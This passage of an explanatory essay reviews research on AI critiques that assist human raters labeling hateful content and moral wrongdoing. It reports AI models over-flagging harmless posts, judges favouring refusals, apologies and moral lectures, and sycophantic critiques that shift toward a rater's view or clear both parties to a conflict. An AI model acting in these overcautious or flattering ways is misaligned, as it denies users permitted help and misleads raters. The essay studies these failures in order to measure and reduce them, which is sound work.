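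In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured how one-sided explanations affect raters. They chose 100 tweets from HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators had labeled each post. The majority had labeled 50 of the tweets "hateful" and the other 50 "normal". The researchers chose the sample so that the annotators were unanimous on only half of each group.

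The researchers then prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to explain why each tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was non-hateful, whatever the annotators had decided. They repeated both prompts with an instruction to think step by step, and used another prompt to request only the tweet's context. In two conditions, raters saw the explanations for "hateful" and "non-hateful" side by side.

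With a group that saw no explanation, this made eight conditions. In each condition, three people rated the hatefulness of each of the 100 tweets from 1 to 5, for a total of 2,400 respondents, all from the United States. The last column below shows the average rating for hateful tweets minus the average for non-hateful ones.

| What raters saw | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
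| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 | 0.84 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Why it is hateful, step by step | 3.25 | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| Why it is not hateful, step by step | 2.69 | 3.81 | 1.12 |
| Both, step by step | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.23 |

The short "hateful" explanations raised the average rating for non-hateful tweets by 0.48 and left the average for hateful tweets almost unchanged. The gap shrank from 0.80 to 0.30, so raters became worse at telling the two groups apart. This is more damaging than a threshold shift, in which both averages would have risen together. The short "non-hateful" explanations lowered both averages by about 0.4 and hardly changed the gap, which is close to a threshold shift.

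In one tweet, the writer suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's tweets. Three raters who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's short explanation for "hateful" was that the tweet downplayed Nazi ideology, and the three raters who read it gave ratings of 4, 1 and 4. Those who read the opposite explanation gave 2, 1 and 1.

For the non-hateful tweets, raters even found the short case for hatefulness more persuasive than the short case against it, by 3.37 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. But some of these tweets contained slurs, and raters who saw no explanation already placed them slightly above the middle of the hatefulness scale. The experiment therefore used contested content, and raters' judgments of a plainly harmless message, like the one about houseplants, may be much harder to change.

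The step-by-step results show that the format of a critique matters a great deal. Wang, Hee and colleagues suggest that the short "hateful" explanations didn't change ratings of the hateful tweets because raters already considered them hateful. But the step-by-step explanations raised the average rating of the same tweets to 4.39, so their ratings could still rise. Ratings of the non-hateful tweets barely changed, and the gap between the two groups widened to 1.14. Each average is based on 150 ratings. If the standard deviation was about 1.3, the difference between gaps of 0.30 and 1.14 is about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

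The reason the format made such a difference is less clear. The researchers suspect that a long explanation for the wrong verdict becomes convoluted and raters notice that it is wrong. But raters scored the two kinds of explanation that called non-hateful tweets hateful as almost equally sound, at 3.47 for step-by-step and 3.49 for short. Perhaps the steps made raters read the tweet more carefully. GPT-3's step-by-step argument that the tweet about Nazis was hateful began by noting that the writer wanted Nazis banned, which weakens the argument.

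Explanations of context alone produced the widest gap, although raters rated them lowest for quality. The published changes for this condition don't match the published averages, so the exact figure of 1.23 is somewhat uncertain.

When raters saw both short explanations, their average ratings were almost the same as with none. Showing both sides removed the push from one-sided explanations, but it didn't help raters tell hateful tweets from non-hateful ones. Labels on individual tweets still changed, more often with the short pair than with the step-by-step pair. Of the 300 people who saw the step-by-step pair, 69 never scrolled to the end, and Wang, Hee and colleagues worry that some raters read only the "hateful" side, which came first. Fewer labels changed once the researchers excluded these 69 people, though people who scroll may just be more careful raters.

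### Did the explanations mislead raters on 20% of the tweets?

Wang, Hee and colleagues also claim that the explanations can cause raters to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They treated scores of 1 and 2 as "non-hateful" and scores of 4 and 5 as "hateful", and took the majority of the three raters as the label. They counted an error whenever this label differed from the majority label of the three raters who had seen no explanation.

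But a second group of three unassisted raters would also have appeared to misclassify some tweets, simply because people disagree about hate speech. If a share p of all possible raters would call a tweet hateful, the chance that a majority of three does so is

q = p²(3 − 2p)

and two separate groups of three will reach different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q).

If two thirds of raters agree about a tweet, the two groups differ 38% of the time. If 90% agree, they differ 5% of the time. Suppose the first figure applies to the half of the sample on which the original annotators split, and the second to the half on which they were unanimous. Two groups that saw no explanations would then disagree on about 22% of the tweets. The inputs are guesses, and scores of 3 complicate the count, but ordinary disagreement could plausibly account for most or all of the 20%.

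Disagreement on this scale is fairly common. In the data Yue used, a single rater missed about 40% of the news comments that most of the other raters called toxic.

The averages are better evidence of distortion, because ordinary disagreement largely cancels out in them and the rise of 0.48 was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). So the short explanations led raters to give more severe ratings, but nobody knows how many labels they changed. Another 300 unassisted ratings would have given a fair comparison.

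### How often newer models over-flag

GPT-3 is obsolete, and its prompts specified which verdict to defend. A critic that chooses its own verdict will do less damage if it seldom mistakes harmless content for harmful. Most recent tests measure only verdicts, so they show how often a critic would start from the wrong verdict but not how well it would argue for it.

Yue compared models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments and found that the models flagged harmless comments more often than a single human rater did. Haiku flagged 18.8% of the comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 23.2% in a 5% sample. The single rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6.5%. The models also caught more of the toxic comments, 65% for Haiku and 75% for Sonnet, compared with 60% for the single rater.

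These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3 for Haiku, 1.4 for Sonnet and 1.8 for the human rater, so the models were worse at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones by the crowd's standard, as well as stricter. When Yue had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd did, its false alarms fell to 5.2%, but it caught just 37% of the toxic comments.

The bias about "you" can create a false finding about online debate. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling by 0.12 points. Giving Haiku the comment each reply answered made the distortion worse.

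False alarms are much rarer on ordinary social media posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,000 random posts from the platform Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. They then tested AI models, giving each one Bluesky's full policy. By their figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrongly flagged about 35 of the 973 harmless posts, and Google's Gemini 3.5 about 15. No model flagged any post in a separate set of 1,000 from verified organizations, such as news media and universities.

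But because harmful posts were rare, these few false alarms made up a large share of the flags. Only 31% of the posts that GPT-5.6 flagged were unsafe, compared with 55% of those that Gemini flagged. A project that asks for critiques only of flagged posts would therefore show its raters many critiques of harmless content. More detailed instructions helped. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding specific rules to short definitions of each harm roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged.

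The type of content also matters. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on about 200 items from each of seven existing collections, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The table shows results for three open models from 2024, with false alarms as a share of harmless items and misses as a share of harmful ones.

| Content | Qwen2.5-32B: false alarms / misses | Gemma-2-9B: false alarms / misses | OLMo-2-7B: false alarms / misses |
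|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts chosen to test for excessive caution | 28% / 0% | 34% / 0% | 9% / 16% |
| Statements about social groups | 19% / 5% | 33% / 2% | 1% / 72% |
| Descriptions of everyday conduct | 9% / 9% | 25% / 6% | 3% / 79% |
| Dialogue | 6% / 6% | 7% / 13% | 2% / 66% |

OLMo rarely raised a false alarm because it rarely flagged anything. It missed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. The newer GPT-5.4-mini was more lenient than strict, with 10% false alarms and 19% misses.

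A model that over-flags under one prompt may not do so under another, even if the two prompts barely differ. When Hu swapped only the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma's false alarms on everyday conduct fell from 26% to 4%, and its misses rose from 6% to 46%.

Newer models also fail to flag some harmful content. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four models sentences identical except for the group they mentioned. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

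The models' reasons changed with their verdicts. In 22 of the 30 sentence patterns in which Hy4 missed hatred of women, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but treated the same words about another group as an attack on that group. Using a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate this difference. As a critic, such a model could persuade raters to abandon correct labels as fluently as an over-flagging model persuades them to accept wrong ones. Where models flagged too many sentences about particular groups, Wang and Song traced most of the difference to reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves.

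*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found that language models over-flagged TikTok comments about border control, but this topic accounted for only about 3% of the disagreements between models and people. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) found that none of eight open models agreed well with human labels on deliberately ambiguous comments from Singapore. The highest Cohen's kappa was about 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

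In other tests, few of the items that a model flagged were false alarms. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), annotators checked 200 conversations between software developers that a language model had called toxic and found only 7 to be non-toxic. The sample excluded conversations that a separate check had already marked as likely errors, so the model's raw error rate was probably higher.

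Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the criterion being applied. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models flagging requests that only mentioned a harmful procedure. These flags were errors because the criterion covered only text with usable instructions. Many real services might still reasonably block such requests, according to the paper.

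### When caution is worth the false alarms

A defender of the cautious critic can reply that the two kinds of error don't cost the same. A false alarm may mean an unhelpful answer or a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed threat may cost a life. If a missed harm is λ times as bad as a false alarm, a rater should flag an item whenever the probability that it is harmful exceeds

1 / (1 + λ)

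With λ = 10, the threshold is about 9%, so most items just above it are harmless, but the rater is still right to flag them. This choice is explicit in some moderation tools. Aegis, a moderation model described in *ExpGuard* (2026), comes in a Defensive version that treats borderline "needs caution" content as unsafe and a Permissive version that treats it as safe.

The argument is sound, but it needs a plausible estimate of how much worse it is to miss a poisoner than to raise a false alarm. At odds of 1 to 999, flagging the houseplant question makes sense only if missing a poisoner is more than 999 times as bad. For the version with the flowerbeds, 20 times as bad would be enough. Flagging must also prevent some of the harm, and refusing to name poisonous houseplants would hardly stop anyone who can look them up.

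The necessary ratio also depends on how common harmful items are. Hu calculates the average cost per item as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of harmful items, FA the false-alarm rate and Miss the miss rate. Across all seven collections, Gemma-2-9B had 27% false alarms and 7.5% misses, which makes it more cautious than GPT-5.4-mini. If half of all items are harmful, Gemma is the cheaper choice once a miss costs about 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. If only 2.7% are harmful, as on Bluesky, a miss has to cost about 53 times as much. This assumes that the error rates stay the same, which they probably wouldn't on easier, everyday posts.

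*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found the same problem with conventional hate-speech classifiers on Twitter. Lowering the cutoff to catch more hate speech filled the output with false positives, many of them tweets that were rude but attacked no protected group.

However much worse a miss is than a false alarm, a critique's extra false alarms are justified only if it also helps raters miss less harm. GPT-3's short "hateful" explanations seem not to meet this condition, since they raised the scores of non-hateful tweets without raising those of hateful ones. The right weighting of misses against false alarms may also differ between uses of the same label. A false alarm in a moderation queue may take up a minute of a reviewer's time, but in training data it can contribute to over-refusal.

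A critic shouldn't exaggerate a risk to make raters cautious, even when caution is justified. Suppose the policy is to flag anything with more than a 9% chance of being harmful, and a message has a 3% chance. A rater who reads an accurate critique will correctly label it harmless. If the critique makes the risk sound like 30%, the rater will follow the same policy and label it harmful. The 9% threshold already accounts for missing a harmful message being worse than flagging a harmless one, so the exaggeration makes the rater count that difference twice.

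## Critiques that moralize

Unlike an over-flagging critique, a moralizing one can describe the harm accurately and still lead the rater to choose a more severe label, because it changes the standard the rater applies. It may contain guesses about bad motives, extra duties, calls for warnings or reproachful language.

### One lie and three critiques

Consider an invented account that a rater has to score from 1 (not wrong) to 7 (extremely wrong):

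> My sister had her housewarming party on Saturday. I told her I had a cold, and I stayed home and watched a film. About thirty other people went.

Here are three critiques that the rater might read first, also invented.

| Kind of critique | Text |
|---|---|
| Factual | The writer lied to their sister about being ill. About thirty other people went to the party. The account doesn't mention any harm to the sister. |
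| Over-flagging | The writer lied to their sister about being ill. This left her to run the party without help, and it will probably do lasting damage to their relationship. |
| Moralizing | The writer lied to their sister about being ill and put their own comfort ahead of an important day in her life. People owe their families honesty. The writer expresses no regret. |

The over-flagging critique makes up one consequence and exaggerates another. A rater can notice this by rereading the account, which doesn't say that the sister needed help.

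Nothing in the account contradicts the moralizing critique. But the remark about comfort is a guess at a motive, since the writer may have been exhausted or afraid of meeting somebody there. The remark about families brings in a general duty that makes an ordinary excuse sound like a betrayal. The writer does not express regret, but nobody asked them to, and the critique makes the lack of regret sound like a second offense.

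A critique can mention duties without moralizing. If the writer had promised to bring the food, the critic should point out the broken promise, because that duty follows from the facts. Strong moral words are also sometimes accurate. A critique that called a beating "physical contact" would make the label too lenient.

### How the labels change

A wrongness score depends on what the rater compares the act with. The lie about the cold might be a 2 compared with the excuses most people make to get out of parties, and a 4 compared with the conduct of a perfectly honest sibling. If the labeling instructions don't specify the comparison, a critique can change the score by supplying one. A critique can also treat an admirable act as required. Calling the sister the next day to confess would be admirable, but few people would say the writer had to do it.

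The experiment by Teng and colleagues gives some evidence that such remarks influence people. But their chatbot talked about duties and harm together, so the experiment can't show how much the talk of duties contributed.

Reproach may also influence raters mainly by revealing the critic's verdict. In the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, a recommendation without an argument swayed people about as much as one with an argument. If raters respond to critiques in the same way, deleting "selfish" from a critique that still ends with "this was wrong" may not change its effect much.

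Moralizing can also affect which of two answers a rater prefers. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write a text to their sister falsely claiming to have a cold. Answer A is just the message, and answer B adds a paragraph on how small lies erode trust. The critic comments that answer A "helps the user deceive a relative without raising the ethical issue". This is true, but it presents the lack of a lecture as a fault, and a rater who liked A for its brevity may now choose B. A critic could make the same complaint about almost any answer that lacks a warning, so over thousands of comparisons the labels would favor answers that have one.

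### How model judges treat refusals and apologies

Research on AI models as judges, which pick the better answer themselves, gives some idea of whether a critic would favor such answers.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares how users and model judges judged 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers. The model judges were GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. A classifier, trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers and about 88% accurate, sorted the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines to help because of harm, law or morality, while in a technical refusal it cites a limitation such as a lack of current data. In a disclaimer, it raises either kind of concern but still gives at least part of an answer. The table shows how often each type won.

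| Type of answer | Number | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 43% | 44% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 27% | 24% |

The models declared fewer ties than users did, which raises all the models' percentages. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14% of comparisons among users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. The corresponding figures for technical refusals were 26%, 31% and 27%. The models chose ethical refusals much more often than users did, and technical refusals only slightly more often. Both models still rejected ethical refusals more often than they chose them.

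Chatbot Arena users mostly see ethical and technical refusals in response to different requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moral language. Many requests that prompt an ethical refusal may be harmful, in which case a judge who prefers the refusal may be right. Pasch takes no position on how often assistants should refuse, but notes that a refusal can serve a good purpose, such as protecting minors, even if users dislike it.

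Ethical disclaimers are closer to answer B, which helps the user and adds a lecture. GPT-4o chose answers with disclaimers exactly as often as ordinary answers. Once the analysis adjusted for length and other features, GPT-4o was 5 percentage points less likely to choose them, and Llama was 11 points less likely. This is evidence against the idea that AI models reward every moral remark.

Users did not punish ethical disclaimers much either. Answers with one won 38% of the time, slightly more than ordinary answers, although they were 6 points less likely to win after the same adjustments. Pasch suggests that users may dislike ethical refusals because they sound moralizing, but a simpler explanation is that users may mind a moral remark far less than getting no help.

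A second line of evidence comes from changing only the wording of an answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics, and added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer. A response still followed the apology, in one example tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The eleven model judges mostly rated an answer as safer when it opened with the apology.

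The score for this test is the percentage of wins for the apologetic copy minus the percentage for the original, so an unbiased judge scores 0. Nine of the eleven models chose the apologetic copy more often, including GPT-4 Turbo (97), GPT-4o (83) and Claude 3 Haiku (67). Cohere's Command R Plus was almost unbiased at −2, and the smaller Command R chose the original more often, scoring −49.

The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, evidently because the answers being compared had real differences. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's answers, compared them with another model's answers and measured how much the first model's win rate changed. It rose by 15 percentage points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o, but by only 1 with Command R Plus or Mistral Large.

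Wordiness had little effect on the judges. When the researchers had Command R lengthen answers without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates changed by more than 2.5 points. In the test with near-identical copies, scores ranged from −25 to 8, and most judges with a clear preference favored the shorter copy. So if a model judge favors an answer that contains a lecture, the answer's length is probably not the reason.

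Checking a judge against human labels won't reliably reveal a bias toward answers that contain apologies. Larger models matched human labels more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently less biased by apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge can score well just by favoring answers that apologize.

Both studies tested model judges. Extending their results to human raters who read critiques assumes that a model that prefers ethical refusals or apologies as a judge will also praise them as a critic, and that raters will be swayed by that praise. The users' dislike of ethical refusals suggests that raters might resist it. But those users wanted help with their own requests, while a paid rater loses nothing when an assistant refuses. The judges were also models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may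 behave differently.

### Are models stricter than people?

A critic could moralize because it applies a stricter standard than the raters do. Whether it is stricter seems to depend on the kind of wrongdoing. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing with the average human ratings. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (the idea that some acts are degrading or impure) less severely. The largest difference was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave particularly low ratings.

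A critic with this pattern could dwell on a hurtful remark and overlook a betrayal. It might still be as strict as people on average, because the two errors would offset each other. For the lie about the cold, it might give too much weight to the sister's feelings and too little to family loyalty.

Earlier results on models that interpret images are similar for sanctity. In *MM-MoralBench* (2024), most models did worst on sanctity violations, which people had rated as the most wrong. The models often classified wrongful scenes as acceptable or unrelated to morality.

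Models punished unfair divisions much more readily than people did in *Outraged AI* (2025), where both could punish at a cost to themselves. The odds that a model would punish were about 12 times the human odds for OpenAI's o3-mini and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped once the split moved from 15 to 15 to 16 to 14, and then stayed high. The cost of punishing also affected their decisions less.

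*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models broadly shared people's preferences but exaggerated them, expressing them almost without exception where people's answers were more mixed. A critic that reacted to everyday conduct in this way would treat a small lapse almost like a serious one.

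Models may also favor what is right in principle over what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models about reporting wrongdoing by people who were more or less close to the person deciding. The models' own decisions matched their judgments of what was morally right better than their predictions of what people would do. They predicted that people would give loyalty much more weight when the wrongdoer was close to them. Because the paper compared the models' decisions with predicted rather than actual human behavior, it can't show that models are stricter than people. But a critic that judged conduct only by what is right in principle would find fault with a lot of ordinary behavior.

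Some measures of moral disagreement can't show who is stricter. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) takes the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model responses that call an action acceptable. If 60% of people accept an action, a lenient model that accepts it 90% of the time and a strict one that accepts it 30% of the time both get a gap of 0.3. A team that wants to know whether its critic is stricter or more lenient than people should use the signed difference.

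Even a signed difference measures only the critic's verdicts, not how much its critiques moralize. A lenient model can moralize at length before reaching a mild verdict, and a strict one can simply list facts.

### The laboratories' rules against preaching

AI developers have written rules against moralizing, a habit that models probably pick up in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lists overcautious behaviors to avoid, including an answer that "lectures or moralizes about topics when the person hasn't asked for ethical guidance". The list also includes needless warnings and unfounded suggestions of bad intent.

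OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows an assistant that declines an illicit request to explain the possible consequences, but "without being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking". In one example, a user asks whether it is bad that they take fentanyl twice a week. The acceptable answer explains the risk of overdose and contamination and suggests where to find support. The unacceptable answer also describes the danger, but opens by saying the assistant cannot "in good conscience" endorse the drug.

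These quotations come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the changes without mentioning moralizing, though they also list some unspecified small edits.

Neither set of rules clearly covers a critic. Anthropic's rule makes an exception for people who ask for ethical guidance, and a developer who asks a model to critique the morality of somebody's conduct has asked for that guidance. OpenAI's rule protects the user from shaming, but the person in the account about the party isn't the user. A model could therefore be polite to everyone who talks to it and still write scathing critiques of people it only reads about. Developers who don't want this should say so in the critic's instructions.

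### Would a hasty rater benefit from a moral reminder?

Raters work fast and can easily overlook moral considerations. Someone who has scored forty accounts in an hour may skim one about a party and miss that the writer deceived a sibling who trusted them. On this view, a critique that mentions honesty between siblings isn't preaching, because it only reminds the rater of something a careful person would have considered anyway.

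This is a good argument for critiques that point out the lie, but the factual critique does that too. If the rater knows about the lie and still considers it trivial, the critic and the rater disagree about values, which the labeling policy should settle.

A moral reminder that is useful for every item belongs in the labeling instructions. Raters may need one, as a defender of moralizing critiques can argue, because people who know that lying is wrong still forget to apply what they know. The instructions could include a reminder to consider anyone the act deceives or lets down, and anything that excuses it. All raters would then get the same reminder for every item, and the project's managers could decide whether they agreed with it. An AI critic might mention honesty when critiquing one account and omit it for the next.

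Raters may stop noticing standing instructions, though, so a reminder beside the item could work better. A trial could test this. Suppose harmless white lies score 2 on average without a reminder and serious frauds score 5. If the reminder raises the averages to 3 and 6, raters have only become stricter. If it leaves the white lies at 2 and raises the frauds to 6, it has helped raters see a difference they were missing.

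Hasty raters may also be the most easily swayed by moralizing critiques. They have little time to consider whether the writer of the account really acted out of selfishness, so they are likely to believe a critic who says so.

### Testing a moral remark

A team can check whether a remark depends on the facts of an item by pasting the remark under a different item. "People owe their families honesty" fits every lie told to a relative, so it doesn't help a rater tell this lie from a worse one. The team can also change an important fact and have the critic write a new critique. For example, they could add that the writer stayed away from the party because a former partner who had threatened them was there. If the critic still complains that the writer put their own comfort first, the complaint has little to do with what happened.

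Some models would probably fail this test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) changed the meaning of moral scenarios by changing a few words. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally. The changes had especially little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models, and the experiment measured ratings rather than critiques.

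A general remark can still be a good reason, since the wrongness of lying does count against the writer. A team therefore also needs to ask whether the critic would have mentioned an equally strong reason on the other side. The moralizing critique leaves out that the lie about the cold spared the sister from hearing that the writer didn't want to come, which some people would give about as much weight as the dishonesty.

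A single omission is weak evidence of bias, because a short critique can't mention everything. A team could test for bias using 100 accounts that each contain one aggravating and one mitigating consideration, rated equally important by a separate panel. If the critic mentions the aggravating consideration in 85 accounts and the mitigating one in 40, it is biased toward blame. If it mentions each in about 60, its critiques show no such bias overall, even if many of them are one-sided. The result depends on the panel, whose members could overlook the same things as the critic. If they cared little about loyalty, for example, the test wouldn't detect that the critic ignored it.

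It also matters whether raters would give the same label if the critique were worded neutrally. The moralizing critique could be reworded as "The writer lied to their sister about being ill and missed her housewarming. The account gives no reason and mentions no regret." The team would then randomly assign raters to read one version or the other. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 390 independent ratings of each version would give the team an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 points.

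The two versions must contain the same facts and the same verdict, or the comparison will measure more than the effect of the wording. To check the facts, the team can ask people outside the experiment to list those in each version, then compare the lists. The team should also check whether the neutral version plays anything down. If scores fall when "brutal" is removed from a critique of a violent assault, the original scores may have been the better ones.

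## Critiques fitted to what the rater seems to think

A critic that is neither harsh nor lenient overall can still distort labels if it gives each rater a critique that suits the rater's own opinion. To do this, the critic needs some sign of what the rater thinks. Consider another invented account, which raters again score for wrongness from 1 to 7:

> A friend missed the last train on Saturday, so I let him sleep in my flatmate's room while she was away. She's asked me to check with her before I have guests, but her phone was off. I washed the sheets afterwards and never told her.

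A rater who thinks this hardly matters could reveal it to the critic in several ways.

| What the critic receives | Example |
|---|---|
| A draft label | "2 out of 7" |
| A written reason | "The friend had nowhere else to go." |
| Earlier labels | Low scores for most accounts of small lies |
| A profile | A note that this rater dislikes strict judgments |
| Tone | "Can we please not make a drama out of this one?" |

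A project may have good reasons to tell a critic what the rater thinks. For example, the critic can't check a draft label without seeing it, and the rater's written reason may show which fact they overlooked.

### Comparing critiques for different readers

A critique is sycophantic if its verdict or emphasis shifts toward the rater's apparent view without a reason in the item being rated. Reading a single critique is usually not enough to tell whether it is sycophantic. For example, "The friend was stranded, and the writer tried to call" is a fair comment on the account, and a critic might make it to any rater. It is sycophantic if the critic makes it only to lenient raters and tells strict ones that the writer ignored the flatmate's request and then hid the visit from her.

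To test whether a critic fits its critiques to the rater's views, a team can compare critiques of the same response written for raters with that view, a different view, and no known view. A language model's wording varies from one run to the next, so the team needs several critiques for each kind of rater to tell a shift from chance.

A critique can be courteous without being sycophantic. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only comments that told the poster they were. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the comments to engage more with the poster's perspective, and kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases. The rewritten comments still scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy, which count features such as validation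 and indirect language.

Courtesy also has benefits. In an experiment with 200 participants, Isley and colleagues found that people rated the courteous versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was slightly larger, 1.66 points, among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so it can't just reflect sympathy with the poster. A critique for a lenient rater could open with a remark that it is easy to feel for the stranded friend and then state that the writer hid the visit. This is only politeness if a strict rater would get the same facts and verdict.

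A critic can also be right to change its critique because of something the rater wrote. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for calling a response sycophantic: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion; the response moves toward it; and the move makes the response's reasoning worse, for instance by dropping a needed correction. A model that changes its answer because of new evidence meets only the first two.

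Suppose the rater's reason mentions that the flatmate's phone was off, which the critic had overlooked. The critique should now be milder. To check that the fact caused the change, a team can give the critic the same fact without the rater's score or opinion. If the critique becomes just as mild, the critic was responding to the fact. Any extra softening when the critic also sees the "2 out of 7" is sycophancy.

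### Feedback on work that the reader likes

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work. In some requests, the user said they liked or disliked the text, or that they had or hadn't written it. The assistants commented more favorably on the same text when the user said they liked it, and less favorably when the user said they disliked it.

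This is close to critique-assisted labeling, because the model comments on a fixed text for a reader who has given an opinion of it. The models tested are now obsolete, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-4o compared the feedback given with and without the user's remark and judged which was more positive. The table shows how often the remark made feedback more positive, leaving out ties, so 50% would mean no overall shift.

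| User's remark | No special instructions | Told to put accuracy before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The instruction to put accuracy first greatly reduced the effect of liking a text but barely reduced the effect of disliking one. A model may take "I really dislike this" as a request to help find faults. That would be natural in conversation, but in a labeling project it would still give harsher critiques to raters who were already inclined to be harsh. A team that tested its critic only with lenient raters could wrongly conclude that the instruction had mostly solved the problem.

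These percentages measure how often the feedback changed direction, and a slightly warmer opening sentence counts as much as a reversed verdict. They also leave out an unreported number of ties. The test therefore shows a consistent tendency, but not how far a rater's label would move.

### Clearing both parties to the same conflict

Verdicts are easier to compare than tone. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that draws partly on the same Reddit forum. They gave eight models posts whose top-voted comment said the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases, ranging from 18% to 65%.

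This figure mixes sycophancy with leniency, because a model that is lenient toward everyone would also clear many of these posters. The top comment is an unreliable standard too. In a study by Isley and colleagues, participants disagreed 27% of the time even when both the top comment and a model had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

ELEPHANT, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, includes a test that doesn't depend on the forum being right. The model reads one party's account of a conflict and, in a separate conversation, the other party's account. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks about going out with her coworkers. A model that tells each of them they did nothing wrong may be siding with whoever is asking.

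Naveed and Fain ran this test on 1,591 pairs. GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties in 24.6% of pairs with no special instructions, in 19.4% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and in 62.7% when told to agree with users even if that made it less accurate.

A single model's sycophancy can vary widely with how it is accessed. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 pairs to each of four models and allowed only a one-word verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through its API, the connection that software developers use, and in 43% through the public chat website. In most other comparisons, the public websites were more sycophantic than the APIs. A team that tests a critic in a chat window may therefore learn little about how it will behave inside a labeling tool.

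The test with both parties still doesn't fully separate sycophancy from leniency. A model that never blamed anyone would clear both sides of every pair, regardless of who was asking. The two accounts also differ, since the mother's version calls it a "much-needed night", so a fair judge who heard only her side might reasonably be milder. Keeping one account and changing only who seems to be telling it is a cleaner comparison.

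### Verdicts about a stranger and replies to the person concerned

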